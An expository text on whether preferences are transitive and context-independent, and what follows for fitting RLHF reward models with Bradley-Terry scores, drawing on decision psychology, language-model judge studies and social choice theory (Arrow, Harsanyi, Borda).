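A is nearer than B on Monday and Friday, B is nearer than C on Monday and Wednesday, and C is nearer than A on Wednesday and Friday. Each day's ranking is transitive, and the cycle appears only in the totals across the three days.

The percentages would be exactly the same if the three days were replaced with three annotators who each have one of these rankings and never change their minds. This is a Condorcet cycle, a circular majority preference among people whose own rankings are all transitive. A cycle in pooled labels therefore doesn't show that any annotator is irrational or even inconsistent.

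Changing rankings can't explain every set of choices. Whenever a ranking puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C. If $P_{AB}$ is the share of choices of A over B, and every choice follows some ranking, then

$$P_{AC} \ge P_{AB} + P_{BC} - 1.$$

The adviser just satisfies this condition, since she chooses A over C one third of the time, which equals the right-hand side. Regenwetter and colleagues contrast her with a second person who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. His majority choices are transitive, but no mixture of rankings could produce these percentages, because the inequality requires him to choose A over C at least 80% of the time.

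The observed choice rates of the student with the cycle of five gambles also fail the test. He chose gamble 1 over gamble 4 in 45% of trials and gamble 4 over gamble 5 in 85%, so the test requires him to choose gamble 1 over gamble 5 in at least 30%. He did so in 15%. But he made only 20 choices for each pair, so the shortfall is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

Regenwetter and colleagues applied the same kind of test to 107 sets of pooled data from earlier studies. Twelve fell outside the limits, but only four by a statistically significant margin, which is no more than chance would produce. They also pointed out that Tversky's significance test was wrong. When Iverson and Falmagne corrected it in 1985, only one of the violations in the gambling experiment remained significant. A Bayesian reanalysis in 2005 favoured Tversky's conclusions but did not consider mixtures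 of rankings.

Passing the test does not prove that people's preferences are transitive either, because pooling can hide real cycles as well as create false ones. If half of a group preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and the other half had the opposite cycle, the group would split evenly on every pair, and the pooled choices would satisfy the inequality.

### Mistakes and real cycles

Regenwetter and colleagues assume that people choose according to some ranking every time. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, contrasts their approach with one in which people have true preferences but sometimes make mistakes. Experimenters can tell mistakes from real cycles by asking the same questions again. Suppose someone ranks A above B and B above C but picks the wrong option 20% of the time. Her answers to the three questions form a cycle with probability

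$$0.8 \cdot 0.8 \cdot 0.2 + 0.2 \cdot 0.2 \cdot 0.8 = 0.16.$$

If someone has transitive preferences, the chance that her mistakes form the same cycle in two rounds is less than 2%. Someone who has cyclic preferences and makes as many mistakes repeats her cycle 26% of the time.

Later experiments found little support for Tversky's account. According to *Risky decision making* (2016), several attempts to replicate the gambling experiment did not reproduce the pattern. One of them was Birnbaum and Gutierrez's *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (2007). Birnbaum (2010) ran three new tests and found few people whose choices fitted any rule of the kind Tversky proposed.

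Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, came to a different conclusion based on six replications. They fitted a simplified version of Tversky's attribute-by-attribute model to each person's choices and found that the majority choices of many individuals violated transitivity in predictable ways. As the adviser shows, changing rankings can produce cyclic majority choices, but unlike Tversky's mechanism, they give no reason to expect the cycles to run in one direction rather than the other. The dispute continues in *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman, 2024), which compares explanations in which people weigh all the attributes with explanations in which they ignore some.

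Individual people seem to rarely have stable cyclic preferences, even over options that experimenters design to produce them. Pooled preferences can still be intransitive, because disagreement among people whose own preferences are transitive can produce a Condorcet cycle.

### The money pump

The best-known argument that people with cyclic preferences should change them is the money pump. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and owns C. A trader offers her B in exchange for C and a penny, and she accepts because she prefers B. She then pays a penny to swap B for A, and another to swap A for C. She now owns C again but is three pence poorer, and the trader can repeat the same trades.

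The main reply is that she can look ahead. Suppose she knows that the trader will make these three offers and will leave as soon as she refuses one. She can predict that if she trades B for A, she will then pay to swap A for C. She prefers B to C, so she refuses the trade and keeps B, having paid only one penny. The simple version of the argument therefore works only on someone who doesn't look ahead, but its defenders have designed longer series of offers to exploit people who do.

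The argument is even weaker against the adviser. She might pay a penny on Monday to meet at the alumni centre and another on Wednesday to meet at the library, but each time she would get the shorter walk she paid for.

A committee of the three annotators is easier to exploit. If it owns C and decides by majority vote, two members will vote to pay to swap C for B, two will vote to pay to swap B for A, and two will vote to pay to swap A for C again. All three members end up poorer, although none of them has cyclic preferences. A successful money pump against a group therefore would not show that any member is irrational.

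### Cycles in language-model data

Ordinary preference data can't show how often annotators' judgments of chatbot responses form cycles. Finding a cycle takes at least three comparisons among the same responses, and in a typical dataset each response appears in only one comparison. Researchers have measured cycles in the judgments of language models instead, because it costs little to have a model compare every pair.

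Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, measured how often a model judge preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C. On UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and rated responses, this happened in 10.8% of samples for Llama-3-8B and 7.6% for Llama-3-70B. These rates don't show that the judges had cyclic preferences, because a judge with a transitive ranking that picked the wrong response 10% of the time would still produce cycles in 9% of triples.

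Raw counts of cycles are also hard to interpret because a single reversed pair can create one cycle or many. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a ranking of 102 items in which one pair is reversed. If the two items are two places apart, the reversal creates one cycle, and if they are at opposite ends of the ranking, it creates 100.

Repeated questions give better evidence. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026), seven language models compared every pair of 50 items many times in each of four tasks. They judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life.

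If a model has one ranking, judges every item with equal noise, and usually chooses A over B and B over C, it should choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. In nearly every case, the models violated this condition more often than chance would explain, and violations remained when the wording of the question and the order of the items were held constant. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

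Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models, each with its own scores and some random guessing. In most cases the mixture predicted choices between new pairs at least as well as a single set of scores, with the largest gains for moral dilemmas and half-lives. A single ranking was enough to fit Gemma 4 31B's choices on every task except jokes.

People's answers to the moral dilemmas, taken from an existing online survey, fitted a mixture of three rankings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, protected children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, protected doctors and executives at the expense of children and pregnant women. Because the survey pooled many people's answers, the rankings may well belong to different people.

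A language model's several rankings may not represent several sets of values. In the factual task of ranking the 50 cities by population, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Denver has only one population, so this variation must reflect confusion. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that errors correlated across comparisons could look like a mixture of rankings.

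Researchers built other cycles in this literature themselves. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took UltraFeedback responses with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and changed which quality decided the winner from one comparison to the next. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B might beat C on helpfulness, and C might beat A on honesty. An annotator who cared only about honesty would rank C first, A second and B third.

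On four datasets of such cycles, Bradley-Terry reward models predicted between 50% and 63% of the comparisons correctly, while a model that can represent cycles predicted all of them. A model that gives each response a single score can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so the low accuracy was inevitable. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) built similar cycles and added a response that beat all the others. Tests like these show whether a model can represent cycles, but not how often people's preferences are cyclic.

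### What scores do to a cycle

Suppose people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability $p$, and developers compare every pair equally often. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model predicts the same number of wins for each response as was observed. Each response wins a share $p$ of its comparisons with one alternative and $1-p$ with the other, and these shares add up to 1. Equal scores predict a share of $\tfrac12$ against each alternative, which also adds up to 1, so the best fit gives all three responses the same score.

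This is true whether $p$ is 51% or 99%. The reward model can't distinguish strong cyclic preferences from indifference. In both cases, training with a KL penalty leaves the three responses in the same proportions as in the reference policy.

The tie disappears if developers compare some pairs more often than others. If $p$ is two thirds and they compare A with B ten times as often as each other pair, the best fit puts A 0.59 above B, with C halfway between. Training then favours A over C, although people choose C over A two thirds of the time.

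A method called Hodge decomposition measures how much of the data scores can represent. Let $s_{ij}$ be the log-odds of choosing option $i$ over option $j$. If people have compared all $n$ options with one another, we can write

$$s_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + c_{ij}, \qquad r_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j s_{ij},$$

where $s_{ii}$ is zero. The score $r_i$ is the option's average log-odds against all the options, including itself. These scores come as close as possible to the observed log-odds, in the sense of least squares. The remainder $c_{ij}$ adds up to zero for each option, so it favours no option overall. Suppose people choose A over B 80% of the time, B over C 80% of the time and C over A 55% of the time.

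| Comparison | Observed log-odds | Difference in scores | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| B over C | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| C over A | 0.2 | −0.8 | 1.0 |

The scores are 0.4 for A, 0 for B and −0.4 for C. They account for only 24% of the sum of the squared log-odds, and the cycle accounts for the remainder. A Bradley-Terry fit gives similar scores, with gaps of 0.34 instead of 0.4, and discards the remainder. With more options, the remainder can combine many cycles, and if some pairs are missing, it can include longer loops that checking triples would not detect.

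Huang and colleagues apply a version of this result to responses that a network represents as points in a continuous space. The split into scores and remainder is again unique, but it depends on how the average weights each region of the space. Changing which responses are included, or their weights, can therefore shift some of a preference between the scores and the remainder.

Transitive preferences can still leave a cyclic remainder. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, but picks the wrong option a quarter of the time on every pair. The log-odds are 1.1 for all three pairs, but scores that fitted the A–B and B–C comparisons would put A 2.2 above C. The decomposition therefore leaves a remainder of 0.37 on each comparison. Developers would have to ask the same people about the same responses more than once to find out whether a remainder comes from mistakes, disagreement or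 real cycles.

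## Do comparisons depend on the other options and on how the question is asked?

Giving each response a fixed score makes sense only if people's choice between two responses doesn't depend on what other options are available or how the question is asked. Psychologists and marketing researchers have found that choices can depend on both, mostly in studies of consumer goods and gambles. There is now some evidence of this from people who rate chatbot responses too.

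### How a third option changes the choice between two

The Bradley-Terry model extends naturally to more than two options. The probability of choosing option $i$ from a set $S$ becomes

$$p(i \mid S) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{k \in S} e^{r_k}}.$$

The odds of choosing $i$ over $j$ are then $e^{r_i - r_j}$, whatever else the set contains. This property is called Luce's independence. Under a weaker condition, regularity, adding an option can't raise the probability of choosing any existing option. Luce's independence implies regularity, because a new option must then take the same proportion of every existing option's share. Choices that violate regularity therefore violate Luce's independence too, but the reverse is not true, as Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025) point out in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*.

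The similarity effect violates only Luce's independence. In the usual example, half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus, and then the bus company paints half of its buses blue. If commuters like both colours equally, half will probably still drive and a quarter will take each colour of bus. The odds of driving over taking a red bus then rise from 1 to 2, whereas Luce's independence requires them to stay at 1. For that to happen, a third of commuters would have to drive and a third take each colour of bus, so a sixth of all commuters would have stopped driving because of the paint. Regularity holds in the more plausible case because neither original option gains share.

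The attraction effect violates regularity as well. In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) asked business students to choose between products, such as a six-pack of beer for $1.80 with a quality rating of 50 out of 100 and another for $2.60 with a rating of 70. Some students also saw a decoy, such as a beer for $1.80 with a rating of 40. The cheap beer dominates this decoy (it is at least as good in every respect and better in one), but the expensive beer doesn't, because it costs more. Students chose decoys only 2% of the time, but across six kinds of product, adding one raised the share of the option that dominated it by 9 percentage points on average. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%.

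Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, showed that a decoy can shift choices in either direction. In a choice between two beers, 31% of students picked the cheaper one. This rose to 43% when he added a beer that only the cheaper one dominated, and fell to 19% when he added a beer that only the more expensive one dominated. He suggested that people who are unsure what they want look for a reason to choose, and that an obviously worse alternative gives them one. Consistent with this explanation, the first decoy raised the cheaper beer's share by 17 points among students who expected to justify their choices to the class, compared with 6 points among students whose choices were confidential.

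Simonson also found a compromise effect, in which an option becomes more popular when it is in the middle of the range. Students chose from sets of three televisions that always included one for $350 with a picture quality of 85 and one for $299 with a quality of 80. When the third was a better television for $503, 51% chose the $350 model and 23% the $299 model. When the third was a worse television for $146, the shares were 43% and 48%. The odds of choosing the $299 model over the $350 model more than doubled, which violates Luce's independence. These shares don't test regularity, because both sets contain three televisions.

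A third option can have this effect even if nobody can choose it. In Simonson's study, half of the students preferred a flat 6 miles away to one in better condition 11 miles away. When Simonson also described a shabbier flat 1 mile away that was no longer available, 66% preferred the flat 6 miles away. A model with a fixed score for each flat can't explain the change, since the choice was still between the same two flats.

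### Does the attraction effect replicate?

Many later experiments reproduced the attraction effect, but most described each option with two numbers. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 19 studies in which people judged at least one quality without numbers, for example by tasting drinks or looking at photographs. None showed an attraction effect. When people chose between cherry and grape Kool-Aid, adding a diluted grape drink lowered the share choosing ordinary grape from 53% to 39%, although this fell just short of statistical significance.

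Frederick and colleagues then changed only how they presented the options. People chose between a 73% chance of $12 and a 28% chance of $33, and some were also offered a decoy, a 28% chance of $30. When the probabilities were written as numbers, the decoy raised the share of people choosing the $33 gamble from 21% to 37%. When the probabilities were drawn as shaded parts of a wheel, the share was 34% without the decoy and 35% with it. *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) reported that 91 attempts to produce the effect yielded only 11 reliable cases, and that pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions made the effect much smaller.

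Simonson replied in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications* that these failures were unsurprising, because people often care more about other things or don't notice that one option dominates another. According to Rath and colleagues, defenders of the effect also excluded cases in which people already strongly preferred one of the main options or had strong feelings about the decoy. But a later study of choices between films avoided all these problems and still found no effect.

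Rath and colleagues propose that the attraction effect also requires people to see the decoy as worse than one option (the target) but not the other (the competitor). Suppose people must pick the rectangle with the largest area. One is 10 wide and 5 high, another is 5 wide and 10 high, and the decoy is 10 wide and 4 high. If width and height are compared separately, only the wide rectangle dominates the decoy. But anyone who judges area will see that both rectangles are larger than the decoy, by 50 to 40. In their experiments, rectangles arranged in a triangle produced no attraction effect overall, while star-shaped figures in the same arrangement did. In pairwise tests of the stars, people had recognised that the decoy was smaller than the target much more reliably than they recognised that it was smaller than the competitor.

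The decoy effect seems to be small in shops. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, analysed 3.6 million wine purchases from a British supermarket chain and found that dominated wines shifted preferences between popular wines by roughly 1%. They had no record of what was on the shelves, so they inferred each shopper's options from what other customers bought in the same shop on the same day.

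The attraction effect is therefore most likely when people are nearly indifferent between the main options, see the important qualities as numbers and easily notice that one option dominates another. Annotators who compare two long answers are in a different position, so the large effects in the beer experiments are a poor guide to how strongly the effect influences annotators. Language models that act as judges may be more susceptible. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between job candidates. For example, one candidate had 3 years of experience in one skill and 6 in another, and the other had the reverse. Adding a candidate with 2 and 5 years made both models more likely to choose the candidate with 3 and 6 in nearly all of the six occupations tested. Warning the models about decoys did not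 remove the effect. These models are old, and the candidates differed only in a few stated qualifications, so newer models that judge full responses may behave differently.

### Choosing and pricing

The answer can also depend on how the question is asked, even when the options stay the same. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic compared people's choices between pairs of gambles with the prices they put on each gamble. One gamble in each pair offered a good chance of a modest win, and the other offered a small chance of a large win. Many people chose the gamble with the likely win but put a higher price on the other.

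Suppose a woman chooses a 90% chance of £10 over a 10% chance of £90, but would sell the first gamble for £8 and the second for no less than £12. She ranks the likely win higher when choosing but lower when setting prices. Differently curved scales can't explain this, because if her choices and prices both increased with a single underlying value, they would put the gambles in the same order, however much one scale stretched the gaps. So even the ordinal information depends on which question she is asked.

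Random mistakes would cause some reversals, but people overprice the unlikely win much more often than they make the opposite error. A common explanation is that people focus more on the size of the prize when they name a price, and more on the chance of winning when they choose. There could still be a single scale that pricing distorts, but we would need a reason to trust choices more than prices, and the reversal doesn't provide one.

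Slovic later argued that people often construct their preferences when asked for them, using whatever considerations come to mind. This would also explain why people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% mortality rate. If annotators construct their preferences too, a system trained on their choices could favour one response while a system trained on their ratings favours the other.

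### Do annotators have preferences to report?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should answer this question before deciding how to combine people's judgments. They distinguish responses in which an annotator has a genuine preference, constructs one on the spot, misreads the task, or answers without having a preference. Political scientists call the last kind a non-attitude, because some survey respondents give nearly random answers when asked the same question months later.

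The researchers looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets. In PRISM, people talked to chatbots and scored the chatbots' replies. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same annotator had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

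These percentages are hard to interpret. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs contained the same response, so in the others the annotator may have noticed a real difference in quality. When an appendix applies the same similarity threshold to about 44,000 PRISM pairs, 55% are inconsistent, so the result depends heavily on which pairs the researchers include. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these one prompt was more harmful than the other.

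Three of the PluriHarms pairs made essentially the same request in different words, so they are a better test. In these pairs, 71% of annotators' paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. In a small follow-up survey, two of 15 participants changed a score by 15 points or more when the wording changed.

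The clearest examples are 44 cases in PRISM in which an annotator rated the same response from the same model to the same prompt more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as mistakes about the task and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. Because they selected only cases with large differences, the sample doesn't show how often people are inconsistent when rating something twice. The classification also relied on the researchers' view of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They counted all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, though some of those annotators may have been careless.

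Ghafouri and colleagues also sorted PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme, relative to random groups of prompts. The half of annotators with less variation rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. The researchers then simulated panels of five annotators who decided by majority whether a prompt's harm rating should be above or below 50. They report that filtering out the more variable annotators flipped the majority's verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

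Annotators whose ratings vary within a theme are not necessarily inconsistent. Someone who rates a question about how a school records grades at 20 and a request for pupils' personal details at 60 may be distinguishing carefully between two privacy questions. Some verdicts would also change with any new panel of five, especially where annotators are evenly divided. In the simulation, panels drawn only from the less variable half of annotators flipped 17 verdicts, while panels drawn only from the more variable half flipped 11. The result shows that the choice of annotators affects harm labels, but it does not show that the excluded annotators lacked genuine preferences.

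The study also used ratings, while most reward models learn from comparisons. If an annotator scores response A at 80 one week and 60 the next, and B at 40 both weeks, her ratings are inconsistent by the 15-point rule, but she still prefers A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete responses is sometimes more direct than answering questions about abstract preferences, and that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They expect more trouble with contested questions, such as whether a response is politically neutral.

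They also answer several objections. One is that a better statistical model could account for the noise, for example by treating someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts as having a weak preference. The researchers agree when the variation comes from legitimate considerations, but not when people have no preference or respond to irrelevant wording. Another objection is that annotators were just inattentive. They reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and vary with the content and framing of the prompts. They also argue that testing for consistency need not be expensive. Repeating 5% of 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They concede that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in other datasets, or whether filtering annotators would improve a reward model.

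### What pairwise questions hide

Annotators who see only two responses at a time can't be influenced by a third response on the screen, but their answers also contain no information about how a third would affect them. Suppose commuters split evenly between driving and a red bus, between driving and a blue bus, and between the two buses. Three equal Bradley-Terry scores fit these choices perfectly. The scores predict that a third of commuters will drive when all three options are available, because nothing in the comparisons shows that the buses are practically the same.

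Some developers show annotators more than two responses at once. For InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, OpenAI had people rank four to nine responses and then split each ranking into pairs. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairs and takes far less work than 36 separate comparisons, but annotators judge each pair with seven other responses in view. Including an obviously worse version of one response could make that response look better. Developers can also fit the whole ranking with the Plackett-Luce model, which applies the formula at the start of this section to the top choice, then to the best of the remaining responses, and so on. The model assumes Luce's independence at every step. There is little direct evidence on whether rankings of chatbot responses violate this assumption, and the experiments with pictures and tastes suggest that any attraction effect may be small.

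Even when people compare only two responses, each response affects how they judge the other. Suppose A is a good answer, A′ is the same answer with one wrong date, and B is organised quite differently. People choose evenly between A and B, but choose A′ over B only 35% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these comparisons scores A 0.6 above A′ and predicts that A would beat A′ 65% of the time. When people see A and A′ side by side, the wrong date stands out, and they choose A 97% of the time, which implies a gap of 3.5. The estimated penalty for the wrong date is almost six times as large when people compare the two versions directly.

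Savage's example of the boy and his two bicycles is an extreme case of this. Huber and colleagues pointed out that decoys can be another. No set of scores fits people who never choose a decoy over the option that dominates it, but sometimes choose the decoy over a third option and sometimes choose that third option over the dominating one.

### Scores that depend on the alternatives

A model can let each option's score depend on the other options instead of fixing it. Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Learning Choice Functions*, trained neural networks to do this. In one version, an option's score is a base value plus an adjustment for each of the other options. In their worked example, $a$ scores 1.1 and $b$ scores 0.8 when the third option is $c$. Replacing $c$ with $d$ changes the scores to 0.7 and 0.9, so the preference switches from $a$ to $b$.

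Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, write the score of option $j$ in a set $S$ as

$$u_j(S) = v_j(\varnothing) + \sum_{k} v_j(\{k\}) + \sum_{k,l} v_j(\{k,l\}) + \dots,$$

where the sums run over the other options in the set. The number $v_j(\varnothing)$ is the option's base score, $v_j(\{k\})$ is the effect of having $k$ in the set, and $v_j(\{k,l\})$ is the additional effect of having both $k$ and $l$. An attraction effect is a positive $v_j(\{k\})$ for a dominated option $k$, and a similarity effect is a negative one for a similar option. A compromise effect is a positive $v_j(\{k,l\})$ when $k$ and $l$ lie on either side of $j$.

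In the bus example, the model can give all three options a base score of zero and have each colour of bus lower the other's score by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. It then predicts that half of commuters drive and a quarter take each colour of bus. It also predicts an even split for every pair, because the two buses lower each other's scores equally. Comparisons of pairs alone therefore can't reveal the adjustment, so to estimate it, developers would have to show people the same or similar options in sets of different sizes.

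The number of adjustments also grows quickly. With ten options, fixed scores require 10 numbers, allowing each option to affect each of the others requires 100, and allowing for every combination of the others requires 5,120. Neural networks can avoid estimating each number separately by learning from the options' features, but many of them mix the effects in ways that are hard to interpret. *DeepHalo* limits how many options can interact at once, which makes the effects easier to separate but rules out interactions among larger groups.

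A developer with such a model would still have to decide which score to use in training, because a chatbot usually gives a single response with no alternatives beside it. The base score $v_j(\varnothing)$, which describes an option on its own, seems a natural choice. Estimating it requires assumptions about how the other options affect people's choices, because choosing from a set of one gives no information about preferences. The developer would also have to decide which of these effects are mistakes. Someone who buys a beer because a worse one is next to it may be making a mistake, but a commuter who keeps driving after the bus company paints its buses is not.

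## What happens when many people's comparisons are fitted with one score?

Developers usually pool comparisons from many annotators and fit one reward model to the combined data. If the annotators disagree about which responses are good, fitting combines their conflicting judgments into one score per response. It therefore works as a voting rule, with annotators as voters and responses as candidates.

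### Arrow's theorem

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. No such rule meets all of these conditions:

- It works for every combination of individual rankings.
- The collective ranking is always complete and transitive.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B (unanimity).
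- The collective ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank A and B (Arrow's independence).
- Nobody is a dictator, whose preferences always decide the collective ranking.

Majority voting on each pair fails only the second condition, because it can produce a Condorcet cycle. The proof shows that any rule that meets the first four conditions has a dictator. In the proof, a group "controls" A over B if the collective ranking puts A above B whenever everyone in the group does and everyone else disagrees.

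1. By unanimity, all the people together control every pair.
2. A group that controls one pair controls every pair. Suppose a group controls A over B and its members rank A first, B second and C third, while everyone else ranks B above both A and C. The collective ranking puts A above B because the group controls that pair, and B above C because everyone agrees, so it puts A above C. The other people may rank A and C either way, and by Arrow's independence no other preferences matter for this pair. The group therefore controls A over C as well, and similar arguments cover the remaining pairs.
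3. A controlling group of two or more people contains a smaller controlling group. Split it into two parts. Let the first rank the options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and everyone else C, A, B. The whole group prefers B to C, so the collective ranking does too. If it also puts A above C, the first part controls that pair, because everyone else prefers C. If it doesn't, it must put B above A, and the second part controls that pair, because everyone else prefers A.
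4. Repeating the third step shrinks the group to one person, who is a dictator.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies the theorem to RLHF. But *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) points out that voting and RLHF differ in ways that affect how such results carry over. For example, a reward model also has to score responses that nobody has compared.

### Cardinal utilities and comparisons between people

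Arrow's theorem is about rankings, but Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that it also holds for cardinal utilities unless we can compare utilities between people. If nothing connects one person's scale to another's, the collective ranking must stay the same when we replace each person's utility $u_i$ with $a_i u_i + b_i$, where $a_i > 0$ and $b_i$ can be different for each person.

If a person's utilities for A and B are 3 and 1, rescaling can turn them into 100 and 99, or any other two numbers in the same order. The only usable information in these two numbers alone is therefore which is larger, so Arrow's theorem applies again. A cardinal scale also allows comparisons between differences in utility, but these require at least three options, and under independence a third option cannot be used to rank A and B.

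A common unit is enough to avoid the theorem's conclusion. If Ann gains 1 from having A instead of B and Bob loses 10, B has the higher total. Multiplying Ann's utilities by 100 would reverse this, so we need to know how her unit compares with Bob's. Their zeros don't matter, because adding a constant to one person's utilities changes the totals for A and B equally. Robbins's doubts about comparing satisfaction between people therefore apply to the comparison of units.

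### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi gave an argument in 1955 for adding up utilities. Suppose each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and so do the group's. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. Then the group's utility must have the form

$$W = \sum_i w_i u_i + c.$$

The theorem holds because the group must be indifferent between lotteries that give everyone the same expected utilities, so $W$ depends only on those expected utilities. An even mixture of two lotteries averages both each person's expected utility and $W$. Because $W$ preserves averages in this way, it is a weighted sum of the expected utilities plus a constant. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites the theorem to justify using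 weighted sums of utilities as the goal of alignment.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. If we double the numbers on Ann's scale, we have to halve her weight to keep the same group preferences, so choosing weights still requires comparing people.

Sen and later John Weymark raised a different objection, that Harsanyi's sum may not be a sum of well-being. Suppose every pound adds equally to the well-being of two people, but both dislike gambling, so their choices between lotteries fit $u(x) = \sqrt{x}$. Giving them £1,000 and £100 produces more total well-being than giving them £500 each. But the square roots add up to 41.6 for the uneven split and 44.7 for the even one, so Harsanyi's sum with equal weights is higher for the even split. The theorem is still correct, but it doesn't support maximising total well-being unless von Neumann-Morgenstern utility measures well-being.

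Harsanyi's defenders can reply that no other scale has a better claim to measure well-being. That reply is weaker if people can also compare the sizes of improvements without thinking about risk, as in Alt's approach. In any case, ordinary preference data contain neither the utilities nor the weights that Harsanyi's formula needs.

### The voting rule behind the Bradley-Terry model

Developers who use the logistic loss have chosen a voting rule, whether or not they meant to. Take one prompt, and suppose that the two responses in each comparison are independent draws from a distribution $D$. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the probability that a random person prefers $y$ to $z$, counting ties as one half. The Borda score of $y$ is the probability that a random person prefers it to a random response:

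$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big].$$

If the model can give each response any score, the best Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof:

1. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to $r(y)$ is $D(y)\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z)) - P(y \succ z)\big]$.
2. At the best fit this is zero, so $B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big]$. The model's predicted average win rate for each response equals the true one.
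3. The right-hand side is $f(r(y))$, where $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}[\sigma(t - r(z))]$ is the same strictly increasing function for every response. A response therefore has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

Suppose three people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and two people rank them in the order B, C, A. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same example with colours instead of responses.

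| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

A beats both other responses by majority vote, yet B gets the highest score. If the developers remove C, A scores 0.41 above B, although nobody's preference between A and B has changed. The Bradley-Terry fit therefore violates Arrow's independence condition. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that gives each response equally often, the trained system gives B 95% of the time when C is included and A 98% of the time when it isn't.

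B could be a reasonable choice, since two people rank A last and nobody ranks B last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable responses over ones that divide people. Critics object that this can favour bland responses.

The rule also implicitly compares the strengths of people's preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Borda score replaces each person's utility for a response with its percentile among the responses in the comparison set, then averages the percentiles. In the example, the preference of each of the two people who favor B over A counts twice as much as that of each of the three who favor A over B, because the two rank C between B and A. This weighting could be a reasonable guess about how strongly they feel, but it depends on which other responses the developers happened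 to include.

Annotators can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If the three people who favour A claim to rank the responses A, C, B, the average win rates become 60% for A, 40% for B and 50% for C, so A comes first.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's labels but isn't an input to the reward model. It includes who the annotator is, which instructions she followed, and random errors in her judgment. The Borda result applies to all of these.

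"Distributional Preference Learning" gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose including this information lowers utility by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 10 units for the other 20%. Average utility rises by 1.2, but 80% of users choose the answer without the information, so the Bradley-Terry model scores that answer about 1.4 higher.

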